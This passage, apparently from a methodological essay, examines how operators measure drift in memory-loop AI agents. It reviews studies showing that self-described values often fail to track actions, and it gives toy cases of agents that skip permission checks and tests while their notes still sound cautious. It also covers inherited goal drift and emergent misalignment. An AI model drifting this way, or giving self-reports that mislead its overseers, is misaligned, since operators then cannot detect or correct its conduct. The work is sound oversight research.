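A supporter of the predictive view can reply that nobody has to rely on one short run. More runs, varied starting points, random-walk comparisons and longer runs all help, but not with every problem:

| Remedy | Clean two-dimensional plot | Dimension estimate | Slope below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent runs | Helps, because a real plane should fit every run | Helps a little: 20 runs of 50 steps raise the limit from 3.4 to 6 | Helps only if one line fits all the runs together |
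| Spread-out starting points | Helps to show whether runs approach the same region | Little help | Helps a lot if one line fits all the runs together |
| Random-walk comparison | Helps: a free walk gives 61% and 15% | Helps: a free walk gives about 2 | Helps: a free walk of 20 steps gives 0.77 |
| Longer runs | Helps only if there is a pull to reveal | Helps very slowly | Helps: a free walk gives 0.90 at 50 steps and 0.95 at 100 |

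The best way to test the two-dimensional plot with extra runs is to find the first two components in one run and measure how much of the variance they explain in another. If the loop moves in a plane, the same two directions should explain most of the variance in both runs. If the runs are random walks spread equally over 1,000 directions, the two directions from the first run will explain only about 0.2% of the variance in the second.

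Adding runs can make a biased slope estimate look reliable. A random walk has a true slope of 1, but averaging the slopes fitted separately to 1,000 walks of 20 steps gives a very precise estimate of 0.77. Fitting one slope to all the walks, with a separate intercept for each, raises the estimate only to 0.86. With one slope and one intercept for all the walks, the average estimate approaches 1, because no single run's later scores have much effect on the shared centre. This last fit assumes that all the runs have the same fixed point, so they should come from copies of one agent.

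Varying the starting point doesn't reduce the bias in the fitted slope if each run is fitted separately. Kiviet and Phillips show that the fitted slope of a random walk with an intercept doesn't depend on where the walk starts. Fitting one line to all the runs makes the different starting points useful, because the experimenter chose the starting scores before any noise arose. The lines that Perez and colleagues fitted across many chains avoid the bias for the same reason.

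A score with a minimum and a maximum can't move freely in both directions when it is near either limit. A caution score that starts at 0.95, for example, has little room to rise, so even random steps will tend to lower it. A fair random-walk comparison has to include the same limits.

An operator can build such a comparison from the agent's own log by listing the changes in score between sessions, reversing the sign of each with probability one half, and adding them up from the original starting score. Any step that would leave the scale is reflected at the edge. This produces a walk with changes of realistic size but no pull. Fitting a line to each of 1,000 such walks shows which slopes arise by chance. If the agent's fitted slope is 0.6 and a fifth of the artificial walks have slopes that low or lower, the log contains little evidence of a pull. Before building the walks, the operator should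 average several ratings of each file, because a rating error tends to reverse itself and the random sign changes remove that tendency.

Longer runs help because a random walk keeps spreading while a settled score doesn't. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe tests based on this growth in variance and range. Across copies of a random walk that start at the same score, the standard deviation is 4.5 step sizes after 20 steps and 7.1 after 50. With a slope of 0.8, it levels off at 1.7. If there is a pull, longer runs also change the component plot. With a slope of 0.8 in every direction, the first component of a 50-step run accounts for less than 20% of the variance instead of 61%.

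But a longer run also gives the rule more time to change. Short parallel runs from different starting points can reveal even slow convergence. Suppose the true slope is 0.99 and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single 20-step run would look like a random walk. If 20 copies start at 0.3 and 20 at 0.7, though, the average gap between the groups shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.33 in 20 steps, a change nearly three times its standard error.

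The difficulty for a memory loop is creating the starting points. To lower the website agent's score from 0.7 to 0.3, someone has to edit its notes or load an older file. Without closure, the altered agent may behave differently from one that reached 0.3 on its own.

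## Whether changes in stated values track changes in behaviour

Even a score that has really settled can mislead an operator if it measures the wrong thing. Rating an agent's notes for caution is easier than finding out how cautiously it acts, because the software has already saved the notes, while testing behaviour requires someone to give the agent tasks and check what it does. Ratings of the notes can reveal stated drift, which is change over time in the values an agent writes down or reports. Operators usually care more about behavioural drift, which is change over time in what the agent does on comparable tasks. The tasks have to be comparable because an agent that moves from correcting spelling to making payments may ask for permission more often without having changed.

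Either kind of drift can occur without the other:

| Statements | Actions | Example from the website agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The notes still include "Search the code before deleting a folder", and the agent still searches. |
| Changed | Changed | After a failure, the agent adds "Ask the owner before removing anything shared" and starts asking. |
| Changed | Same | The agent expands its note on caution from a sentence to a page, but still deletes old folders without asking. |
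| Same | Changed | The self-description still contains the word "careful", but after saving records of many successful shortcuts, the agent stops running tests. |

### Statements that settle while actions drift

Suppose the website agent rewrites a short description of itself after every session, and a second model rates the description for caution. The rating s follows a simple map:

s(t+1) = 0.5s(t) + 0.4

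Let b be the share of risky tasks in which the agent asks the owner before acting. As its file fills with shortcuts that went well, the agent asks less often:

b(t+1) = b(t) − 0.03

| Session | Stated caution s | Caution in action b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.794 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.50 |

A map fitted to the ratings would predict them exactly. Each rating depends only on the previous one, by a rule that doesn't change, and after any edit to the description the ratings return to 0.8, halving the gap each session. An operator who took them as a measure of conduct would report that the agent had become slightly more cautious and then stabilised, even though the share of risky tasks in which it asked first fell from 80% to 50% over the same period.

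Adding past ratings wouldn't help, because b has no influence on s. The operator has to measure the actions themselves.

### Profiles that agents edit themselves

The simulation by Ng and colleagues records changes in agents' stated values as they happen. Its 25 agents all run on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They live on a 50-by-50 grid, lose water every turn and die when they run out. Each agent, from the medic to the poisoner, starts with a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The software keeps the original profile, gives the agent an editable copy, and includes both in the model's input every turn. As in *Generative Agents*, the model reflects once the importance ratings of new memories reach a threshold, and it can then revise the copy.

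Over nine runs of up to 300 turns, the agents added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The prompts never use the term "self-deception", but the reflection prompt shows the model two versions of the agent and asks whether it should change, which may encourage this kind of writing. The researchers also chose the themes used to group the boundaries after reading them.

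The threshold for reflection varied across a separate set of 40-turn runs. Agents made five revisions at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150, and the first revision came on average at turn 19, 27 and 35 respectively. Each threshold had only one run, but the software's design would produce this pattern. A stated score can therefore be stable for reasons unrelated to the agent's values. At the highest threshold, 24 of the 25 profiles never changed, largely because the agents rarely had an opportunity to revise them (15 of the 25 also died). Their memories kept growing, so their actions could have changed throughout.

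Ng and colleagues state that their measure doesn't by itself show that an agent's actions changed. They could have checked this, since the software logs every action and lets agents violate their own boundaries. One of their hypotheses predicts that agents which describe their violations as justified will later revise more boundaries. Testing it requires comparing actions with memories. They list this comparison as a planned test but report no result. They also report no comparison between the boundaries an agent added and what it did afterwards.

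The most detailed case is Hale, a water trader who revised his profile five times in one run. He eventually described himself as "capable of self-deception" and coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without doing so effectively. He never completed a trade, but this does not show that his conduct stayed the same. A trade in this world requires two neighbouring agents to submit exactly matching offers in the same turn, so Hale could have changed his approach completely and still not traded.

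### What questionnaires predict

Studies that compare models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour test the link more directly, although without a memory loop. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The models also wrote 2,500 answers to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of these answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

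| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of model ratings with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness, which covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests, is the closest of these traits to a caution score. People and model judges largely agreed on which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions didn't help predict guardedness. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity was a partial exception, though with only 25 models its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

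The self-reports were also very consistent. A model's scores on one half of its runs correlated at 0.965 or higher with its scores on the other half. An operator could therefore get almost the same questionnaire score every week and learn little about how the agent behaves.

Using a second model to rate the behaviour may not solve this. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras treats this difference as suggestive, since it rests on a single test without correction for multiple comparisons. If the difference is real, an operator who used language models to rate both an agent's notes and its actions could find agreement between them that human raters would not.

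In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard human personality questionnaires, then tested them on tasks adapted from psychology that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy (going along with a user's opinion). About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the largest model from the Qwen family, 82% of associations were in the expected direction.

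They also tried to change the traits, which is the closest either questionnaire study comes to editing an agent's self-description. Instructing models to be agreeable greatly increased their self-rated agreeableness (regression coefficient 3.95) but did not produce the expected change in sycophancy (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). However, the sycophancy task measured whether a model abandoned its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, and a model could follow an instruction to be agreeable by disagreeing politely.

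Some of the gap may also reflect the age of the models. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared stated values with chosen actions and found agreement rates mostly below 0.25 for models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, but 0.653 for GPT-4o-mini, the best performer. But Contreras studied much newer models and still found almost no relationship for most traits.

### Actions that follow other stored text

An agent's behaviour can also change because of stored text unrelated to its own values. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents professional tasks and five or six memories about the user's private life. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue with a tool that offers "quick" or "comprehensive" validation. The skimming habit is no reason to choose the quick check. The researchers counted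 how many critical settings became worse than in runs without memories.

Across eight models, memories that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift made 38% to 83% of the critical settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of similar length. These are worst-case figures, because an automated process had repeatedly rewritten each of the 105 scenarios to maximise the effect. Some of the memories shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

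The memories described the user and weren't lessons the agents had written for themselves, and the benchmark measured tool settings, not stated values. Still, it shows how the last row of the first table could arise. A model that rates an agent's notes for caution would probably ignore a remark about novels, so the rating could stay the same while the agent chose riskier settings. Summarising can make the problem worse. When Dabas and colleagues used standard memory software to select what to store, it often dropped the private context and saved the preference as a general rule.

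The record of past actions can have a similar effect. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in a simulated investment fund, while outside messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. When the whole budget is invested, the drift score is the share of it in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed at or near zero.

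The researchers then had the newer models continue from the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and some adopted its drift. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually appeared to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. In a longer version where the goal changed partway through, most models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. If those stocks made up 40% of the fund, the drift score would be 0.4, even if the agent stated its goal perfectly.

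Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted inherited drift in the investment simulation. The other models may have drifted partly because they misunderstood the budget. When the instructions made clear that it included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently, though most other models improved only slightly or not at all. Most models recovered in a second simulation, in which agents ordered a queue of hospital patients.

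One experiment used the agent's own history, which makes it more like a memory loop. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote its standing instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. For some models, then, a record of past actions can outweigh a new statement of the goal.

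### When a statement is also an instruction

Despite these results, there is a strong argument that an agent's stated values can affect what it does. Nobody in the questionnaire studies fed the model's answers back to it, but a self-description in a notes file is an input as well as an output. If the software loads it before every step, it works as an instruction, so a change in the description can directly change behaviour.

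There is good evidence that stored text can change an agent's behaviour. Reflexion's agents completed more tasks because they read their own lessons. Tallam's edit to a self-description changed the agent's answers, though restoring the original text only partly reversed the change. Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B as it chose a tool setting. Memories about the user shifted that activity in the same direction as explicit instructions to favour traits such as speed or low cost. Stored text can therefore influence an agent much as an instruction does, even when it isn't worded as one.

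The invented case can include this influence. Suppose that each session the agent's actions still lose 0.03 of their caution, but also move a fraction k of the way towards the caution in its description:

b(t+1) = b(t) − 0.03 + k(s(t) − b(t))

If the description stays at 0.8, b settles at 0.8 − 0.03/k, where the two effects balance. It settles at 0.7 if k is 0.3, and falls slowly to 0.5 if k is 0.1. If k is 0, the description has no influence and b keeps declining.

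If the operator then holds the description at 0.6, with k at 0.3, b eventually falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The agent ends up less cautious than its description, but a change in the description eventually produces an equal change in behaviour. Ratings of the text would then be too high but still useful for forecasting.

The text's influence on behaviour probably depends on how specific it is. An agent can follow "Ask the owner before removing anything shared" without much interpretation, but it has to work out what "I value caution" means in a particular task. The weak effect of the agreeable persona on sycophancy fits this explanation, as does the improvement in GPT-5-mini once its instructions mentioned existing stocks, though neither experiment compared specific and general notes directly. The moral boundaries in the simulation by Ng and colleagues also vary in specificity. "I will not kill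 a child" clearly rules out an action, whereas a promise not to rationalise inaction doesn't specify what the agent should do.

### Differences between models and changes within one

The correlation of 0.09 in the study by Contreras is measured across different models, so knowing which models describe themselves as cautious tells us little about which ones act cautiously. The correlation doesn't show whether an agent that starts to describe itself as less cautious also starts to act less cautiously.

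Suppose three agents have these scores before and after a month of work:

| Agent | Stated caution | Caution in action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 0.5 |

On either date, the correlation between stated caution and caution in action across the three agents is zero, because the agents use different standards when they describe themselves. Within each agent, though, a fall of 0.1 in stated caution comes with an equal fall in caution in action.

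Stated scores can also correlate perfectly with behaviour across agents without tracking changes in it. Suppose three agents have constant stated caution scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and their action scores start at the same values but fall by 0.03 per session. After ten sessions, the action scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The correlation between stated and action scores across the three agents is 1 throughout.

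A constant error in self-description does little harm when the aim is to detect change. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that 24 models overestimated their own altruism by 12 percentage points on average. If an agent always overestimated by exactly 12 points, its statements would track every change in its behaviour. They become less reliable for detecting change when the size of the error varies over time.

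Han and colleagues looked for associations within each model, using repeated runs with different system prompts and sampling settings. But those runs didn't follow an agent as it accumulated experience. A model's self-ratings may also vary too little between runs to reveal a relationship that would be obvious after a large change.

### Measuring both before and after a change

Two studies measured statements and behaviour in the same models before and after something changed. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models about safety, moral dilemmas or politics and gave them related tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. They repeated both tests after the model had debated, faced persuasion, read long texts or done research. These percentages show how often the position changed:

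| Model and activity | Changed statements | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion with factual arguments | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in stated values and changes in behaviour often go together but differ in size. The percentages alone can't show how often both changed on the same question. For Claude 4 Sonnet after a debate, both could have changed on anywhere from none to 24.9% of the questions. Some of the changes may also be random variation, which a researcher could estimate by repeating both tests with nothing in between.

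The timing matters more for an iterated map. When the researchers varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. A map fitted only to the statements would have shown the model as settled while its actions were still changing, as in the invented case. The added text came from another model's arguments, so it is unclear whether an agent's own notes would produce the same pattern.

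*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) gives the best evidence that models' statements about themselves can track their behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and two smaller GPT-4.1 models on false trivia answers or insecure code, which made the models harmful in many other ways, and then retrained them on correct examples. Across 15 versions of these models, self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the harmfulness of the models' answers.

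The statements were less reliable during recovery. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of models trained on trivia fell from 0.71 to 0.43 after retraining, while the original models averaged 0.07. Their self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, against an original value of about 0.04. Retraining reversed about 44% of the increase in harmfulness but 83% of the increase in the self-rating. This gap was mostly in the two smaller models.

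The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten answers to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. Their experiment also changed the models' weights, whereas most memory loops change only the text. Even so, an operator who relied on the self-ratings to check a repair would have thought it more complete than it was.

### What repeated measurement would show

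Testing whether stated values and behaviour drift together in a memory loop would require measuring both in the same agent after every session. A researcher could save the text state, rate the notes, and run copies of the agent on a fixed set of tasks. Discarding the copies afterwards would keep the tests out of the agent's memory, which is how Ding and colleagues handled their questions about preferences.

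Small changes in behaviour take many tasks to detect. Suppose the agent asks before acting in 80% of risky tasks at the start and 50% after ten sessions. With 20 independent tasks at each point, this difference is about twice its standard error. With 100 tasks, it is nearly five times. Detecting the average fall of 3 percentage points from one session to the next would take about 1,400 tasks at each point, so comparing sessions that are further apart is more practical.

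The correlation between the two series would be a poor test, because any two quantities that each rise or fall over time will be correlated. In the invented case without the pull from the description, the correlation over sessions 0 to 10 is −0.78, although neither quantity affects the other. A better test is whether an unusually large change in the notes accompanies or precedes an unusually large change in behaviour. If the notes change first, rating them could give an early warning, but if behaviour changes first, the notes may only be recording what the agent has already started to do.

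Even consistent timing wouldn't prove that the notes caused the change, because one failed task could make an agent both write a stricter note and act more carefully. The researcher could test this by changing only the self-description in half of the copies and holding it fixed. If k is 0.3, lowering the description from 0.8 to 0.6 would reduce the share of risky tasks in which the agent asks first by 6 percentage points after one session and by about 19 after ten. If k is 0, the edited and unedited copies would keep behaving alike.

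## Whether an attractor belongs to the agent or to the measurement

Rating an agent's notes and testing its actions can give different pictures of the same agent. Two ways of rating the same notes can also give different results for how cautious the agent is, whether it has settled, how many attractors it has, and whether it is in a cycle. Some features of a plotted score come from the rating method rather than the agent's text.

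### How a measure can merge, hide or create an attractor

In the second toy map, the caution score settles at either 0.2 or 0.8. Suppose the operator asks a judge how extreme the notes are instead of how cautious they are. The new score is the distance from the midpoint, w = |v − 0.5|, which is 0.3 at both attractors. Because the toy map is symmetrical about 0.5, this score even has closure:

w(t+1) = w(t) × (1.18 − 2w(t)²)

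This map has a single attractor, at 0.3, and forecasts w without error. But it can't distinguish an agent that is becoming too timid to work from one that is about to stop asking permission.

Infrequent or averaged measurements can hide a cycle. If caution follows f(v) = 1 − v and alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, an operator who rates the notes after every second session records 0.9 each time. An operator who averages each pair of sessions records 0.5, a value the agent never has. Kaplanski's main measure works partly like such an average because it covers the last 4,000 characters of the history, which hold six or seven outputs in his continuation loop. It would therefore blur any alternation between one output and the next.

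A rating scale with a maximum can create an attractor where none exists. Suppose the strictness of an agent's notes rises by 2 every session, but the judge can't give a score above 10. After session 3, the operator deletes some warnings to see whether the score recovers:

| Moment | Underlying strictness | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Session 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Session 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Session 2 | 12 | 10 |
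| Session 3 | 14 | 10 |
| After the deletion | 9 | 9 |
| Session 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Session 5 | 13 | 10 |

The recorded score approaches 10, stays there, and returns after a disturbance, so it passes the usual tests for an attractor even though the underlying strictness has no fixed point. Tallam's trained agent scored 7.0 on a scale that stops at 7, so its apparent attractor may also come from the scale. One remedy is to show the judge two versions of the notes and ask which is stricter, since a comparison has no maximum score.

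Coarse scales have a milder version of this problem. If a judge scores in whole numbers, a steady rise from 5.6 to 6.4 appears as a constant 6.

### One run with five attractors, two or one

Tacheny's experiments show how much a threshold can matter with real text. He reports two 50-step loops that used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and started from the same sentence: "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." In the first loop, the prompt asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural and fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. Each output replaced the one before.

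For his clustering algorithm, he required a similarity of at least 0.8 between neighbouring texts and tolerated two failures in a row. He varied only the dispersion limit, the greatest distance allowed between a text and its cluster's centre:

| Dispersion limit | Clusters | Steps they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0–3, 6–12, 15–17, 20–27, 30–47 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–18, 21–50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–50 |

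Since Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a cluster, the same run has five, two or one attractors, depending on which of three clustering limits is used. He interprets the five as small phases of refinement within one broad region, and takes the similar pattern at all three limits as evidence that the convergence is real.

However, a text that never converges can produce much the same table. Suppose a text moves in a straight line, 0.01 further from its starting point at every step, and similarity falls by the same amount as distance grows. If each new cluster starts at the text that ended the previous one, the algorithm finds three clusters at a limit of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3, because a wider limit groups a longer stretch of the path into one cluster.

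The gaps between the clusters also look like products of the algorithm. Every gap is exactly two steps long, as it would be if the third failure in a row closed one cluster and opened the next. The count of five is doubtful too. With the limit set at 0.1, the centres of the first two clusters are only 0.02 apart (a similarity of 0.98), and so are the centres of the last two. The algorithm still counts these clusters separately because it requires each cluster to be an almost unbroken stretch of steps. It therefore counts two attractors when a loop leaves a region and comes back, although such a return usually indicates a single attractor.

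Tacheny reports dispersions of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080 for the five clusters, so the last two are looser than the first three. This contradicts his claim that the clusters became steadily tighter.

The similarities themselves are better evidence of settling. Consecutive texts had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. The published texts partly support this, since after 50 rewrites the sentence is still about music uniting people. But shared emotion, which the original doesn't mention, first appears at step 20 and remains at the end, while "generations" has become "time zones".

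The sentence also grew longer, from 11 words at the start to 15, 20, 18, 22 and 27 at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Measured by topic, the run had settled, but its word count was still rising when it stopped. With only one run, we can't tell whether that rise was a lasting trend or chance.

### A cycle that the definition excludes

In the second loop, the model's prompt was to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea "in an abstract way". The algorithm found no clusters at any of the three limits. Tacheny classifies this loop as exploratory, meaning it keeps moving without a stable attractor.

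Tacheny's definitions would give the same answer for a perfectly regular loop. Suppose a loop alternates between two texts whose similarity is 0.4. Every consecutive pair then falls below the required 0.8, so no cluster can form, even with a higher dispersion limit. His "oscillatory" category doesn't cover this loop either, because it requires alternation among clusters, which means the loop has to stay near each place for a few steps before it moves on. His result therefore doesn't rule out a two-step cycle. Comparing each text with the one two steps earlier would reveal such a cycle, but he reports only comparisons with the previous text and the first one.

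The texts he published closely resemble a two-step cycle. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered text describes reality or truth as subjective, fluid or chaotic, and every odd-numbered text describes it as objective, fixed or ordered. Some sentences nearly repeat. The text at step 14 describes reality as "a unified, objective truth that exists independently of human perception", and the text at step 35 describes it as "an objective, unchanging truth that exists independently of human perception".

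If a text scores 1 for describing reality as fixed and 0 for describing it as fluid, the last 31 texts follow f(v) = 1 − v exactly. The alternation isn't perfect throughout, since steps 17 to 20 all favour subjectivity, and around step 40 the contrast changes from subjective versus objective to chaos versus order. The categories also come from reading the texts afterwards, so ratings by someone who didn't know the hypothesis would be stronger evidence. Still, the prompt should produce a cycle, because negating a negation tends to restore the original claim. Tacheny's appendix describes "continuous oscillation between opposing philosophical positions", although he states elsewhere that his experiments showed no oscillatory regime.

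Kaplanski does include a test for two-step cycles. He compares the average distance between consecutive texts with the average distance between texts two steps apart. His labels for similar loops are almost the reverse of Tacheny's:

| Loop | Tacheny | Kaplanski |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or paraphrase | Contractive (settles in one region) | Oscillatory |
| Summarise and negate | Exploratory (never settles) | Absorbing (collapses into a small region) |

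The studies used different models, prompts, embeddings and definitions, so the definitions may not be the only reason they disagree. But a reader who knows only that a loop is "contractive" can't tell what the loop would look like in another study.

### Changing the scale and changing the embedding

Tacheny argues that his results would hold under any change of similarity measure that keeps similarities in the same order. This is true if the thresholds change too. For example, squaring every similarity keeps the order, and the algorithm makes the same decisions if the researcher also changes the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 and converts the dispersion limit in the same way.

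Squaring the similarities without adjusting the thresholds can change the result. In the rewriting run, the similarities between consecutive texts drop from a range of 0.82 to 0.95 to a range of 0.67 to 0.90. Any pair that started below about 0.89 now falls short of the 0.8 threshold, which every pair had met before. Raw cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two embeddings, could cause the opposite error and let unrelated texts into the same cluster at that threshold. Tacheny notes that it tends to be high even for unrelated texts, which is why he first converted it to a scale based on human ratings.

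Changing the embedding can do more damage, because it can change the order itself. Consider three versions of a note:

- A: "Ask the owner before deleting a folder."
- B: "Never ask the owner before deleting a folder."
- C: "Check with whoever runs the site prior to removing a directory."

An embedding that mainly reflects wording would put A closer to B, while one that reflects the instruction would put A closer to C. No rescaling of the first set of similarities can produce the second. If an agent's note alternates between A and B, the wording-based embedding shows almost no movement, but the instruction-based one shows a two-step cycle. Tacheny lists his use of a single embedding as a limitation and leaves open whether the patterns he found come from the loop or from the embedding.

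If the note alternates between A and C instead, it becomes the kind of paraphrase cycle that Wang and colleagues found with edit distance:

| Compared with | Edit distance | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version | Large | Almost none |
| The version before that | None | None |

This run is a two-step cycle when measured by edit distance and nearly constant when measured by meaning. Both descriptions are correct, and which one is useful depends on the operator's purpose. The cycle is harmless if the agent asks permission under either wording. But if the software finds notes by matching keywords, a search for "folder" will find the note only half the time.

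### Clusters that change with the analysis

Kaplanski usually sorts his embeddings with k-means, which divides any set of points into as many clusters as the researcher requests. He chose the number of basins in his main analysis, 12, and k-means would have returned that many even if the points had been spread evenly.

Kaplanski checked how much this setting matters. One of his measures is the share of runs that change cluster when he inserts text and are still in the new cluster at the end. With 400 tokens inserted into the loop with limited history, this share was 16% with 12 clusters, 10% with four, and 39.5% with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups of points and sets their number automatically. When he embedded only the latest output instead of the last 4,000 characters, the figure for 12 clusters rose from 16% to 27%. He points out that every figure is below 50%, his threshold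 for lasting redirection. That conclusion holds, but the estimates of how often redirection lasts differ by a factor of four.

Another of his checks suggests that some clusters partly record the topic of the starting text. He tested whether the embedding at step 10 of a 40-step run could predict the cluster that the run would occupy near the end. The starting texts came in families, such as philosophical questions or requests for practical advice. He tested the predictions first on families that were also in the training data, then on families that weren't:

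| Loop | Accuracy, familiar families | Accuracy, new families |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | 80% | 73% |
| Paraphrase | 90% | 60% |
| Summarise and negate | 91% | 63% |
| Dialogue | 60% | 34% |

The threshold for a successful prediction was 70%. Predictions reached this threshold for three loops with familiar families, but only for the continuation loop with new ones. A paraphrase of a philosophical question is still a philosophical question, so an early text can predict the final cluster even if the loop does not draw texts towards any cluster.

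### A dip that faded in longer runs

The step at which a run stops is also a measurement choice. Kaplanski inserted much more text into the loop that kept its full history. After 30 steps, runs were less likely to have stayed in their new cluster with 2,000 inserted tokens than with either 1,500 or 3,000. This dip could suggest that inserting 2,000 tokens moves the loop somewhere less stable.

To see whether the dip would last, he continued the runs for 50 more steps. He scored them once with the original clusters and once with clusters fitted again to the whole extended set. The dip is the average of the two outer shares minus the middle one:

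| Clusters fitted to | Measured at step | 1,500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | Dip (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 30 steps | 29 | 51% | 31% | 40% | 14.3 |
| Original 30 steps | 79 | 53% | 46% | 46% | 3.9 |
| All 80 steps | 29 | 19% | 15% | 22% | 5.5 |
| All 80 steps | 79 | 15% | 15% | 16% | 0.0 |

With the original clusters, the dip shrank by 73%. With these clusters, the 2,000-token runs mostly just caught up with the others, though Kaplanski denies that they did. Their share rose by 15 points, compared with 2 and 6 points for the other two token amounts.

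The 73% is imprecise. The 95% interval at step 79 runs from a dip of 15.8 points to a rise of 6.8, which includes both no dip and the original dip. He also designed the extension after seeing the dip and doesn't present it as a confirmatory test.

The effect of the clusters is easier to see. At step 29, refitting them cut the share for 1,500 tokens from 51% to 19%, although the runs were the same. The dip also depended on the number of clusters and almost disappeared when he fitted three instead of 12.

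About half of the original dip came from recording the new cluster immediately after inserting the text. An insertion of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters, but his measure covers only the last 4,000, so it included none of the model's own writing. When he waited three more steps, the dip fell from 14.0 to 6.5 points. His escape rate avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which new cluster a run enters, and it differed by only 5 points across the three amounts of text.

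### Convergence that several measures detect

Some convergence is strong enough to appear under several measures or to be obvious to anyone who reads the transcripts, so these examples don't show that every attractor is an artefact.

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2 13B, take turns for 50 steps. These were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Each model read only the other's last output, with no instructions. The researchers inspected 50 conversations by hand and found that 35 fell into repetition. One began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of sentences such as "I like to go to the local pharmacy."

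Maiti and colleagues then compared consecutive outputs by embedding distance, shared words, shared short phrases, and the change in a coherence score. They counted a conversation as converged when a distance stayed below a cut-off for three steps. Embedding distance gave the clearest signal, the two overlap measures showed similar trends, and coherence was less steady.

The agreement is real but less independent than it looks. The researchers chose the cut-offs using conversations they had already labelled by hand, so the measures were likely to match the labels. All four measures also compare only consecutive outputs. If the two models had each kept repeating a different phrase, the conversation would have been stuck in a two-step cycle, but the distances might not have fallen.

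In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied loops closer to an agent with memory. Three copies of a model talked without a set topic or task. The software gave each copy its recent messages and older ones retrieved from a long-term store. Each of the five models had three runs of 1,000 rounds, and most tests of possible remedies lasted 200 rounds.

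The researchers embedded the text of every ten-round stretch and measured its distance from the first stretch. This distance rose early and then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Online discussions between people, matched for topic and length, moved further, by 0.140 on average.

Meanwhile, the number of different words used so far kept growing and did not level off. This count can't fall, so it could never have shown a return to an earlier state, but it could have shown a plateau. The conversations' vocabulary was therefore still changing, even though their embedding distance from the starting point had nearly stopped increasing.

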